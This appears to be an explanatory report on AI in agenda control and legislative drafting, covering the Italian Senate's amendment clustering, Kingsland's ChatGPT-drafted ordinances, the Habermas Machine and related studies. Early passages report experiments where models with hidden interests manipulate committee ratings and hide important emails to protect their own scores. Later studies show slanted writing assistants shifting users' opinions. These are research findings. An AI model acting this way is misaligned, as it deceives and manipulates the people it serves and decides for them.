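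The design covers five voting rules and four sets of instructions, which range from voting sincerely to getting the best possible winner. Testing four models would produce 9,600 responses, but the paper reports no language model results, only baselines for judging later ones. In elections where an insincere ballot can help, a random ballot improves the result 22% of the time, while a program that tries every possible ballot always does. None of the five rules involves a sequence of votes, and the model never chooses the options.

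In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings. In the committee setting, which made up 1,080 of the scenarios, five AI agents privately rated four candidates, for example for a job or a grant, then discussed them for two rounds and rated them again. One agent had a private connection to one of the candidates. The researchers varied how weak that candidate was, what the connected agent stood to gain, and whether its instructions banned manipulation, allowed it or fell somewhere in between.

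The experiment mainly measured how much higher the agent rated its own candidate than comparable ones before the discussion began. The strength of the candidates affected this bias almost twice as much as the instructions did. When the instructions allowed manipulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own candidate 20 out of 20 on every criterion and gave comparable rivals zero. This shows that a model with a hidden interest may score unfairly. But the agent did not choose the candidates, arrange the votes or combine any decisions, so the experiment doesn't measure agenda control.

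Another of the study's settings more closely resembles an agenda setter's power to keep a proposal from coming up at all. An agent sorted 20 emails for a manager, and a hidden instruction told it that messages on one topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. The researchers compared how often the agent hid important messages on that topic with how often it hid other important messages. When the instructions allowed it to hide messages, the gap between the two rates ranged from 25 to 72 percentage points for four of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no gap in nearly every version of the test. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of about 20 points even when the instructions told it never to let the topic affect its decisions.

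Using either setting to predict how a model would arrange a council's votes would be risky. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five settings, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, where zero means no relationship. For example, the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product.

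## Where does AI already order votes and write proposals?

Parliaments already use software to group amendments and plan the order of votes, and politicians and their staff use chatbots to write proposals and summaries. No documented case involves a system searching for an order or a package that would make a chosen side win. In most cases, someone with too much to read or write gave part of the work to a program, and the result went to a vote.

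### Grouping amendments in the Italian Senate

In 2015 Roberto Calderoli, a senator from Italy's League party, filed 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform. FIRSTonline reported that the majority filed three and another party, Forza Italia, filed 1,173. Voting on Calderoli's amendments at one per second, day and night, would have taken more than two and a half years. Filing so many amendments is a way of using the agenda, because existing law stays in force while the bill is stuck.

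In *Automated Clustering of Similar Amendments*, a talk for the physics laboratory CERN, Notarstefano (2016) described the Senate as "clogged by computer-generated amendments". He proposed automatically grouping similar amendments so that the Senate could use its procedures to get rid of them together.

The Senate's IT office later built a program for this, Similis, with a public research institute. Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate*, explain how it works:

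1. The program takes all the amendments to a bill, removes common words such as "the", and cuts the remaining words down to their stems.
2. It counts how often each word or number occurs in each amendment.
3. It compares every pair of amendments by cosine similarity. This is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.
4. Each amendment starts in a group of its own, and the program keeps merging the most similar groups. It allows a merger only if every pair of amendments in the new group has a similarity of at least 0.8.
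5. Clerks see the groups as coloured cells in the application they use to manage amendments, with a bar that shows how close each group's texts are to identical.

Similis therefore compares wording, not meaning. Two amendments in the Senate's test data read, in translation, "In paragraph 1, letter s), delete number 1)" and "In paragraph 1, letter s), delete number 2)". Leaving out the small words, the counts are:

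| | 1 | paragraph | letter | s | delete | number | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First amendment | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second amendment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To calculate the cosine similarity, the program multiplies the two counts in each column and adds the results, which gives 7. It then divides by the square root of the sum of squares for each row, which is 3 for the first amendment and about 2.65 for the second. The similarity is about 0.88, so the program puts the two amendments in the same group, although they would delete different parts of the bill.

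A single vote on true duplicate amendments is not bundling, because they all propose the same change. But Similis also grouped amendments that read only "Delete the article", because the number of the article was stored outside the text. If nobody noticed this mistake, one vote would decide two separate deletions, and a senator who wanted only one of them could not vote for it alone. Similis made many mistakes of this kind in its first test.

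To test Similis, Senate staff sorted the amendments to two bills into groups by hand. Agnoloni and colleagues then scored how well the program's groups matched the staff's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| | Bill 1248 | Bill 2272 |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments | 1,247 | 659 |
| Amendments that staff left ungrouped | 485 | 246 |
| Groups that staff made | 266 | 139 |
| Similis's score using words alone | 0.71 | 0.95 |
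| Score with references turned into codes | 0.87 | 0.95 |

For the last row, another program replaced each reference to a part of the bill with a single code, so that references to different parts counted as different words. This made little difference to bill 2272, which had few amendments of the "delete number 1" type. On a second common measure, the score for bill 1248 rose from 0.35 to 0.83.

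Sajeva, Iannucci and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering Amendments with Semantic Embeddings*, tested a language model, which can match texts that have the same meaning but different wording, on bill 1248. It scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.71 that Similis got from words alone but below the 0.87 that Similis had already reached with the codes. The language-model version also ignored which article an amendment referred to, so it could repeat the "Delete the article" mistake.

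In 2022 Similis was installed in the Senate's working system as an experimental feature that clerks could try. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of parliaments, also describes it as an experiment, meant for peaks in workload, such as those caused by filibusters. By 2024, Sajeva and colleagues wrote that Similis "currently" did the Senate's grouping, so it has probably become a regular tool.

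The IPU reports that a person still has to review the program's groups and approve or change them, and that the Senate takes no decision without supervision. Agnoloni and colleagues fixed the 0.8 threshold so that clerks would not have to adjust it. The IPU's *Amendment and legislative text similarity assessment tool* (2024), a plan that the Senate wrote, instead lets staff change the settings. This gives them more control over the groups, including the ability to rerun the program until they get the groups they want. There is no sign that a grouping has ever changed the result of a vote.

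Similis could not have handled Calderoli's 82,730,460 amendments, because it has to compare every pair. That is manageable for the few thousand amendments a bill usually attracts, but his would have made about 3.4 quadrillion pairs.

### Calculating the order of votes

The Senate has also planned an AI application to calculate the order in which to vote on amendments, as described in the IPU's *Automatic sequencing of the voting order on amendments* (2024). Under the plan, staff select the amendments to a text, and the application orders them using predefined rules. Staff then review the order and make small changes by hand, taking "political evaluations and considerations" into account. If the first result does not meet their expectations, they can change the criteria and recalculate. The final order goes to the chamber.

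The Senate's rules limit the choice of voting order. According to Agnoloni and colleagues, the Senate starts with the amendments that would change the bill most and works towards those closest to its original text. It votes on a proposed change to an amendment before the amendment itself. Once it adopts an amendment, it drops any later ones that conflict with it.

When the question is a single number, this rule leads sincere voters to the Condorcet winner. Suppose a bill gives a library $50,000, and three members want $40,000, $70,000 and $100,000. They have three amendments to consider, in thousands of dollars:

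| Order | Amendment | Distance from the bill's 50 | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 40 | The one who wants 100 |
| Second | 20 | 30 | None |
| Third | 70 | 20 | The ones who want 70 and 100 |

The library gets $70,000, which is the Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner also wins with any other set of numbers. Amendments that come up before it fail, because a majority would rather wait for it. When its turn comes, every remaining option is closer to the bill's figure than it is. The remaining options therefore all lie on the same side of the Condorcet winner, and the same majority prefers it to all of them.

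But when proposals differ in kind, somebody has to judge which one would change the bill most. Suppose a bill would build a library on the vacant plot, one amendment would build a clinic instead, and another would create a park. All three members prefer any of these to an empty plot, and they rank them like this, best first:

- Voter 1: clinic, library, park
- Voter 2: library, park, clinic
- Voter 3: park, clinic, library

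If the park counts as the bigger change, it comes up first and gets only voter 3's support. The clinic then beats the library with the votes of voters 1 and 3. If the clinic counts as the bigger change, it comes up first and gets only voter 1's support. The park then also fails, and the library stays in the bill. So whoever decides which change is bigger also decides whether the council builds the clinic or the library.

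An ordering program would make choices like this according to its criteria whenever amendments touch on several questions. In the Senate's plan, staff control the criteria and can override the result. That keeps people in charge, but it also lets somebody recalculate the order until a convenient one appears. The plan counts a low number of manual adjustments as a sign of success, which could discourage staff from correcting the program.

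It is unclear whether the Senate uses this tool routinely. The IPU warns that a use case like this one describes how a system should work rather than what happened. There is also no evidence that the tool has affected a vote.

### A data centre ordinance in Georgia

A chatbot that writes a text has more influence than a tool that sorts existing texts, because it can settle details that nobody asked about. The most detailed evidence comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people.

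For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent his entire ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

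Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found rules proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and on 23 December 2025 told ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the final document, including the preamble, the water and noise standards, and the rules for testing generators.

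Spell was the official who submitted the ordinance, which the council passed 3–0 on 9 March 2026 with one member absent. Before the vote, one council member praised the work and said, "I don't know who put it together." AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's findings, adds that nobody told the council about the AI drafting before it voted on Spell's texts.

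The ordinance put many questions to a single vote. According to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), it limited major data centres to light and heavy industrial zones and required a special permit. The centres had to be 500 feet from residential zones, or 300 feet in some cases, use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and meet noise limits.

Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that Kingsland's ordinance referred to a heavy industrial district, which the city's zoning code does not have, and let the city manager waive the cooling requirement. It is unclear whether the waiver came from ChatGPT, Spell or the DeKalb rules. A council member who wanted limits on data centres but noticed and disliked the waiver could have moved to strike it out.

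The council had reason to accept even an imperfect draft, because rejecting it would leave the city with no standards when a data centre might be on its way. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a bad default like this lets a drafter pass a wide range of texts. The council could have amended the draft or sent it back, but it had no rival draft to choose instead.

Eleven days after the vote, the businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions, and Kingsland had not held one, though Spell says it may not have needed to. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while drafting an email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

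In a public notice, Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and said that the city needed to do more work on how the ordinance fitted its zoning rules. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports that Spell recommended a moratorium on data centres, and that Tovey withdrew his request after environmental objections and a plea from the commander of a nearby naval submarine base. Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026) reports that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

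ChatGPT's text became law, at least for a while, but it is harder to say whether the council would have decided differently with a human drafter. Spell chose the subject and the model text, and a person could also have forgotten the hearing or copied the name of a zone that Kingsland lacked.

### Water fees and quick approvals

A less prominent Kingsland ordinance is better evidence that a chatbot changed the substance of a law. It dealt with backflow, which happens when used water runs back into the public supply. Raw Story reports that ChatGPT offered to turn Spell's draft into a full ordinance, add a resolution setting fees, and write a guide for staff. Spell replied "yes" each time. Two weeks later, the city approved the package almost unchanged.

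The package included a $25 annual registration fee, which the city's water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. Downing adds that the superintendent did not recognise another of the fees.

In this case, ChatGPT suggested the fee resolution itself rather than just putting someone else's idea into words. Spell could have declined the suggestion, the superintendent could have corrected the fees, and the council could have struck them out. Of all these cases, this one gives the clearest sign that AI changed an outcome, since the city approved a charge that its own expert considers wrong. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT was trying to raise money. The fee looks like an ordinary drafting mistake that none of them stopped.

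AI Governance Institute reports that some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. A single prompt to ChatGPT produced a policy under Title VI, a federal ban on discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The policy passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Spell told Hsieh that people review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text unchanged when it needs no editing.

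The time spent on a text is a poor measure of the chatbot's influence. Someone may have read the result after a three-minute session. Federal law also determines much of what a Title VI policy must contain, so its drafter has fewer choices than the drafter of a new zoning rule or fee.

Kingsland may not be typical. It was the only government in Hsieh's search to hand over a full history, and Spell runs a small operation and often does the work of a lawyer or grant writer himself. Reporters for OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) requested two years of chat logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington state. In most of the logs they received, staff used ChatGPT for mundane tasks such as fixing code, formatting spreadsheets, summarising meeting notes or softening the tone of an email. But AI use in government is growing. Transformer cites a survey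 in which more than 40% of US public sector employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024.

### Who wrote the text, and who chose its aim?

The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an AI-written ordinance in 2023, more than two years before Kingsland's data centre vote. Jeantet and Savarese (2023) report in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* that councilman Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a proposal to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He presented the text to his colleagues unchanged and didn't reveal where it came from until after it had passed.

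Rosário had decided what the ordinance should do before ChatGPT drafted it. His colleagues could have amended or rejected it like any other proposal. Because ChatGPT's role was secret, they didn't know that they might need to check the text more carefully, but there is no evidence that they would have voted differently if Rosário had written the same policy himself.

WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reports a dispute in Fulton County, Georgia, over whether AI had written legislation. Commissioner Dana Barrett accused two fellow commissioners of using AI to draft all or part of four items on the agenda for a September 2026 meeting. Marvin Arrington Jr. had filed three of them, one on food resilience, one on public comment, and one to dissolve the county's ethics board and change its ethics procedure. Bob Ellis had filed the fourth, a revision of the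 ethics code.

Barrett had run the texts through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. "Voters did not elect AI to represent them," she said. Arrington replied that Barrett had mistaken "a software-generated probability for proof" and was distracting from the substance. At the meeting, commissioners mostly discussed the policies.

Arrington has a point about the evidence. The Kingsland chat logs show what Spell asked for and what ChatGPT added. A detector can at best suggest that certain sentences came from a machine, and even a perfect one could not show whose idea it was to dissolve the ethics board. If a commissioner wanted that and asked a chatbot to write it up, the commissioner still chose the proposal and the chatbot influenced only the details. The other commissioners could amend those details or vote the item down. The dispute provides no evidence that AI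 changed a result.

### Drafts that pile up in Congress and Brussels

In the US House of Representatives, lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into legal text. In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-written drafts were straining the office, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked with it. One person who had advised the office on the technology said that fixing an AI draft takes its lawyers longer than writing the bill from scratch (Stan 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). Four congressional staffers told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House.

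The office already had a lot to do. Legislative counsel Warren Burke gave these figures in testimony in March 2026:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Bills the office prepared in the 118th Congress | 30,494 |
| Bills actually introduced in that Congress | 10,564 |
| Amendments the office prepared in that Congress | 21,484, up 46% on the 114th |
| Attorneys in the first session of the current Congress | 78, up 59% since the 116th |
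| Support staff in the same session | 23 |
| Change in attorneys' average experience since the 116th | Down 22% |
| Attorneys with less than ten years' service | 58% |

If those 78 attorneys had split the whole workload of the 118th Congress evenly, each would have prepared about 390 bills and 275 amendments in two years.

The figures do not show how much of this work AI created. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025, well before the staffers described AI use as becoming routine. Demand has other causes too. BPC Action's *BPCA FY27 Leg Branch House Appropriations Requests*, a submission from an advocacy group, says that drafting requests have "skyrocketed" and points to the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, which requires Congress to be more explicit when it delegates authority to agencies. The claim that AI drafts take longer to fix rests on one anonymous person's account. It is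 plausible, because a lawyer checking an AI draft has to work out what each clause was meant to do, which a lawyer who wrote the bill would already know.

The lawyers can rewrite an AI draft, and the member decides whether to introduce it. House guidance also bars staff from using AI to finalise legislation. So a chatbot mostly influences the first version, and none of the reports identifies a bill that passed, failed or changed because of one. The pressure on the office could still affect agenda control. If AI makes first drafts easy to produce but the same few lawyers must work on every draft, the order in which they handle requests will affect whose proposals are ready in time.

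The European Parliament has a similar problem with amendments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports that officials are worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which refer to laws that do not exist. No count is available, and one would be hard to produce because members do not have to disclose their use of AI. The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a member who received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, which the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove.

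An amendment that cites a nonexistent law can mislead members about what their vote would do, although the member who files it can correct it and colleagues can reject it. The reports do not say that any such amendment passed. Faulty amendments are more likely to take up staff time, because a member can produce one in minutes and staff then have to check it. This can cause delay as a filibuster does, even if the member doesn't intend it. Chiocchetti also said that AI can help staff sort through thousands of amendments, so it may both add to their work and help them do it.

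AI drafting can also weaken other people's monopoly on proposals by helping legislators with little staff write their own. State senators in South Dakota have no full-time staff. One of them, Amber Hulse, told The Washington Post for *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. Without it, a senator in her position might have to rely on a draft from a lobbyist or the governor's office. In Washington, a Republican aide said he uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills.

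### A summary with Claude's name in it

In the summer of 2026, members of the House filed hundreds of amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and their offices could describe each one in a short summary. The summary for an amendment from Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida began with a garbled line that included the time 11:25 AM and the words "Claude responded:". One of her staffers had copied an answer from Anthropic's chatbot into the public record without editing it.

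When a screenshot spread online, Luna wrote that it was "not a shocker" and that "most staff use it." She later told The Washington Post that her staffer prefers Claude and that there was "nothing illegal about him doing a summary". Her comments confirm that the staffer used AI for the summary but leave open whether AI also wrote the amendment.

With hundreds of amendments to consider, many members will read only the summaries. Luna's summary also described the text as identical to a bill from an earlier Congress. A reader who trusted that would have had no reason to compare the two, so an error in that claim could have misled them about what the amendment did. Luna's office could have corrected the summary before filing it, and any member could have read the amendment itself. There is no evidence that the garbled line changed anyone's vote. People noticed it because it was obviously wrong,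 but an important clause missing from a fluent summary would have been much harder to spot.

The House Rules Committee had far more power over these amendments than Claude did, because it decides which ones reach the floor. Picon (2026), in *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*, reports that the House was due to consider hundreds of them at the end of June. The committee blocked two proposals to speed up the Pentagon's reviews of wind projects and a bipartisan plan for a bureau of energy security at the State Department, so the House could not vote on them, however well a member or a chatbot had drafted and summarised them.

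## Do AI-written drafts change what people decide?

Nobody can rerun Kingsland's vote with a human-written ordinance to see whether the council would have decided differently, but experiments can make that kind of comparison. In these experiments, people often prefer AI-written statements to human-written ones, and their opinions can shift when they write with an AI system's help. However, the experiments mostly measure opinions and approval, not binding votes.

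### A machine that writes the group's statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for a group to endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like this:

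1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. Another model uses each person's opinion to predict how she would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule to decide which statements the group will see.
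5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another directly. The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK.

In one experiment, 75 groups of six each had one member act as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus if the group liked their statements best. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for those statements being longer. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at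 summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

The criticism stage helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate test, they also preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions the machine made without those criticisms.

### Do opinions move too?

Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their own positions before and after the sessions. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly as if one member of a five-person group had joined the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

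Reading other people's views doesn't seem to explain the change. When 372 other participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not rise. But opinions also converged in the rounds where participants preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so mediation in general may be the cause, rather than AI in particular.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and an analysis of the wording found that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants' own positions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

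The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who were representative of the UK population. Support moved in a consistent direction on five of its nine questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
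| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |

The evidence is strongest for asylum and prisons, and weaker for the other three. Two of the positions went from minority to majority support, so a vote after the sessions might have had a different result from one before. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

Every group in the assembly used the machine, so it is unclear how much the AI-written statements contributed. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards a position more often when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant link, but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so a small effect remains possible.

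### Which statements reach the group

The machine can also affect the outcome without changing anyone's mind, because it decides which statements the group can choose from. Suppose five council members use it to agree on a plan for the vacant plot. They would rank three possible plans like this, best first:

- Voters 1 and 2: library, library with a weekly clinic, full clinic
- Voters 3 and 4: full clinic, library with a weekly clinic, library
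- Voter 5: library with a weekly clinic, library, full clinic

The library with a weekly clinic is the Condorcet winner, because it beats each of the other plans 3–2. The table shows how it could still lose.

| What the system does | Winner |
|---|---|
| Writes all three plans and predicts every ranking correctly | Library with a weekly clinic |
| Never writes the combined plan | Library |
| Writes all three, but predicts that voter 5 likes the library best | Library |

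Members rank the statements themselves, so they can correct the wrong prediction, but only if the system hasn't already dropped the combined plan. A member could ask for that plan in her criticism, which is a little like moving an amendment, but the machine would still write the text.

Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule that blocks one form of agenda control. Near-identical statements do not split the vote under this rule, so nobody can weaken a popular plan by adding copies of it, but no voting rule can select a plan that the system never wrote.

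In January 2026, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, several of whom had helped build the system, reviewed its prospects in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They report that the original machine had no special way of making its candidate statements diverse, beyond not suggesting exactly the same text twice. They also report that predicting rankings and holding the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the high endorsement of its statements. The hidden selection step therefore makes a real difference to what the group approves.

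Predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. Those people would then have less influence on which statements the group sees. The 2026 review suggests showing participants the predictions so they can correct any errors.

Participants had no say in the questions either. A language model wrote most of the roughly 5,500 questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This filtering was sensible for an experiment, but in a council, the power to remove questions could be used to keep a subject off the agenda.

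The 2026 review warns that a machine seeking the approval of 1,000 people might write something short and bland. It suggests dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. But whoever assigns the seats could affect the result. Suppose nine people sit at three tables of three, and five prefer a library to a clinic. If everyone at one table wants the library and two of the three people at each other table want the clinic, two of the three tables will back the clinic. This assumes that each table's statement follows its majority, though a good compromise might not.

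Approval ratings would not reveal any of these problems, because people can rate only the statements they see. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws a similar lesson from published criticism of the Habermas Machine, arguing that participants also need to be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents what they said.

### Sharing out the writing

One response is to let more people, or their software, write the candidate statements. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews her, keeps notes on her views and joins discussions while she is away. Any agent can add a statement if an important position seems to be missing, so no central model writes all the options. All the agents rank the statements.

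However, the agents tend to write alike. On a measure where 1 means identical, opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents wrote them from their notes and 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another. A hundred agents may therefore offer much less choice than a hundred people would.

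Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a single statement. No method was best at both representing the agents' views and giving a policymaker something definite to act on, so choosing a method means deciding how much precision to give up for wider agreement.

In *Agora*, people write the policies and AI only predicts support for them. In its trial, 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, and GPT-4.1 used interviews with 90 people to estimate how they would react. The estimates matched positions those people had already stated in 82% of cases. Students could see predicted support rise or fall as they edited, and the most popular drafts could win them $50. A wrong prediction could therefore lead a writer to drop a clause that people would have supported. The trial can't show how often this happened, because it measured only what the students learned and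 how good their statements were.

### Guaranteeing a place for large groups

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, address the problem of missing options mathematically. Their example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could only choose between staying in the European Union and leaving it, even if a compromise would have had more support. Their method uses a language model to write a set of statements that represents the range of opinion, with a mathematical guarantee about how representative the set is.

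Suppose 100 people are to have five statements, so that each statement represents 20 of them. The method works in steps:

1. The model looks for the statement that would satisfy its 20th most satisfied reader as much as possible.
2. The process matches that statement to the 20 people who like it best and sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the people who remain until there are five statements.

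The guarantee means that if 20 or more people would all rate some statement at, say, 8 out of 10 or higher, at least one of them has been matched to a statement she rates 8 or higher. This holds for every possible statement, including those nobody has thought of.

To see why, suppose that 20 people had this complaint, and consider the moment when the process set the first of them aside. Until then all 20 were available, so the model could have chosen their statement, which all of them would have rated at least 8. The model chose the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, so that rating must have been at least 8. So everyone matched to the chosen statement, including the first member of the group, rated it at least 8, and the complaint is false.

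The guarantee protects a group only from having all its members poorly matched, so it is weaker than it may sound. It also depends on the number of statements. A minority of 30 people is large enough to claim one of five statements, but not one of two, which would take 50 people. Whoever sets the number can therefore decide which minorities the guarantee protects.

The proof also assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's reaction perfectly. In a sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. A group then has to be larger, or more poorly represented, before it has a valid complaint. The process runs without anyone knowing how large the errors are, so users must measure them separately to know how much protection they have.

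In a small trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues used the approach to turn the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements, which they showed to 100 other people. Of these, 84 said the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But someone still has to turn the five statements into a proposal for a vote.

### Statements for Swiss parties

An October 2026 thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies a setting closer to a legislature. It builds AI agents to represent 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. The agents then discuss 12 legislative projects that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026.

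For each party and project, a separate model writes four candidate statements meant to reconcile the views within the party. The agents rate and criticise them, and the highest-rated statement becomes the basis for the next round. After five rounds, the study compares the AI-written statements with the party's own press release. It divides the party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records, and counts a faction as covered if its agents rate the text at least 3.75 out of 5 on average.

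The table shows how often the AI-written statements covered significantly more factions than the press release did. The last column repeats the comparison using ratings based directly on the lawmakers' speeches about the same projects.

| Party | Projects where AI did better, rated by agents | Projects where AI did better, rated from speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
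| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

The comparison favours the AI-written statements, because the model revised them using feedback from the same agents that scored them. The parties wrote their press releases without that feedback, and aimed to persuade voters rather than to mention every view in the party. The agents are also better stand-ins for some parties than for others. Their ratings of press releases had a correlation of 0.68 with the speech-based ratings for the Social Democrats, but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party.

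No lawmaker rated these statements or voted on them. Each agent's position followed the lawmaker's recorded vote, so the study could not test whether a different draft would have changed that vote. In one example, The Centre's press release and the AI-written statement both opposed a climate fund because of its cost. The AI-written statement also raised worries about centralisation and pressure on the cantons, but left out the party's point about existing spending on biodiversity. The thesis warns that combining every faction's concerns into one voice may hide disagreements voters need to know about.

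AI agents may also agree more readily than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports this problem when agents repeat discussions that human groups have already had. An agenda setter who tested a draft on simulated members could therefore overestimate its support.

### Assistants with an opinion

Most officials who draft with AI use a chatbot or a writing assistant rather than a mediator. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of a writing assistant that favors one side of an issue. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either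 that social media is good or that it is bad.

People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as people who wrote alone. The assistant that was critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Each assistant shifted the average opinion in the posts by about half a standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ.

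The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the opposite direction, so merely having help with writing can't explain the result.

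Laziness explains only part of the effect, because people who spent four to six minutes on the post, plenty of time for five sentences, still wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's view. Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced.

The assistant's slant affected people's posts more than their beliefs. An official who drafts with a slanted assistant might therefore submit a text that favors the assistant's position more strongly than she does.

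*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study published in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, found the same pattern. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved towards the AI assistant's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

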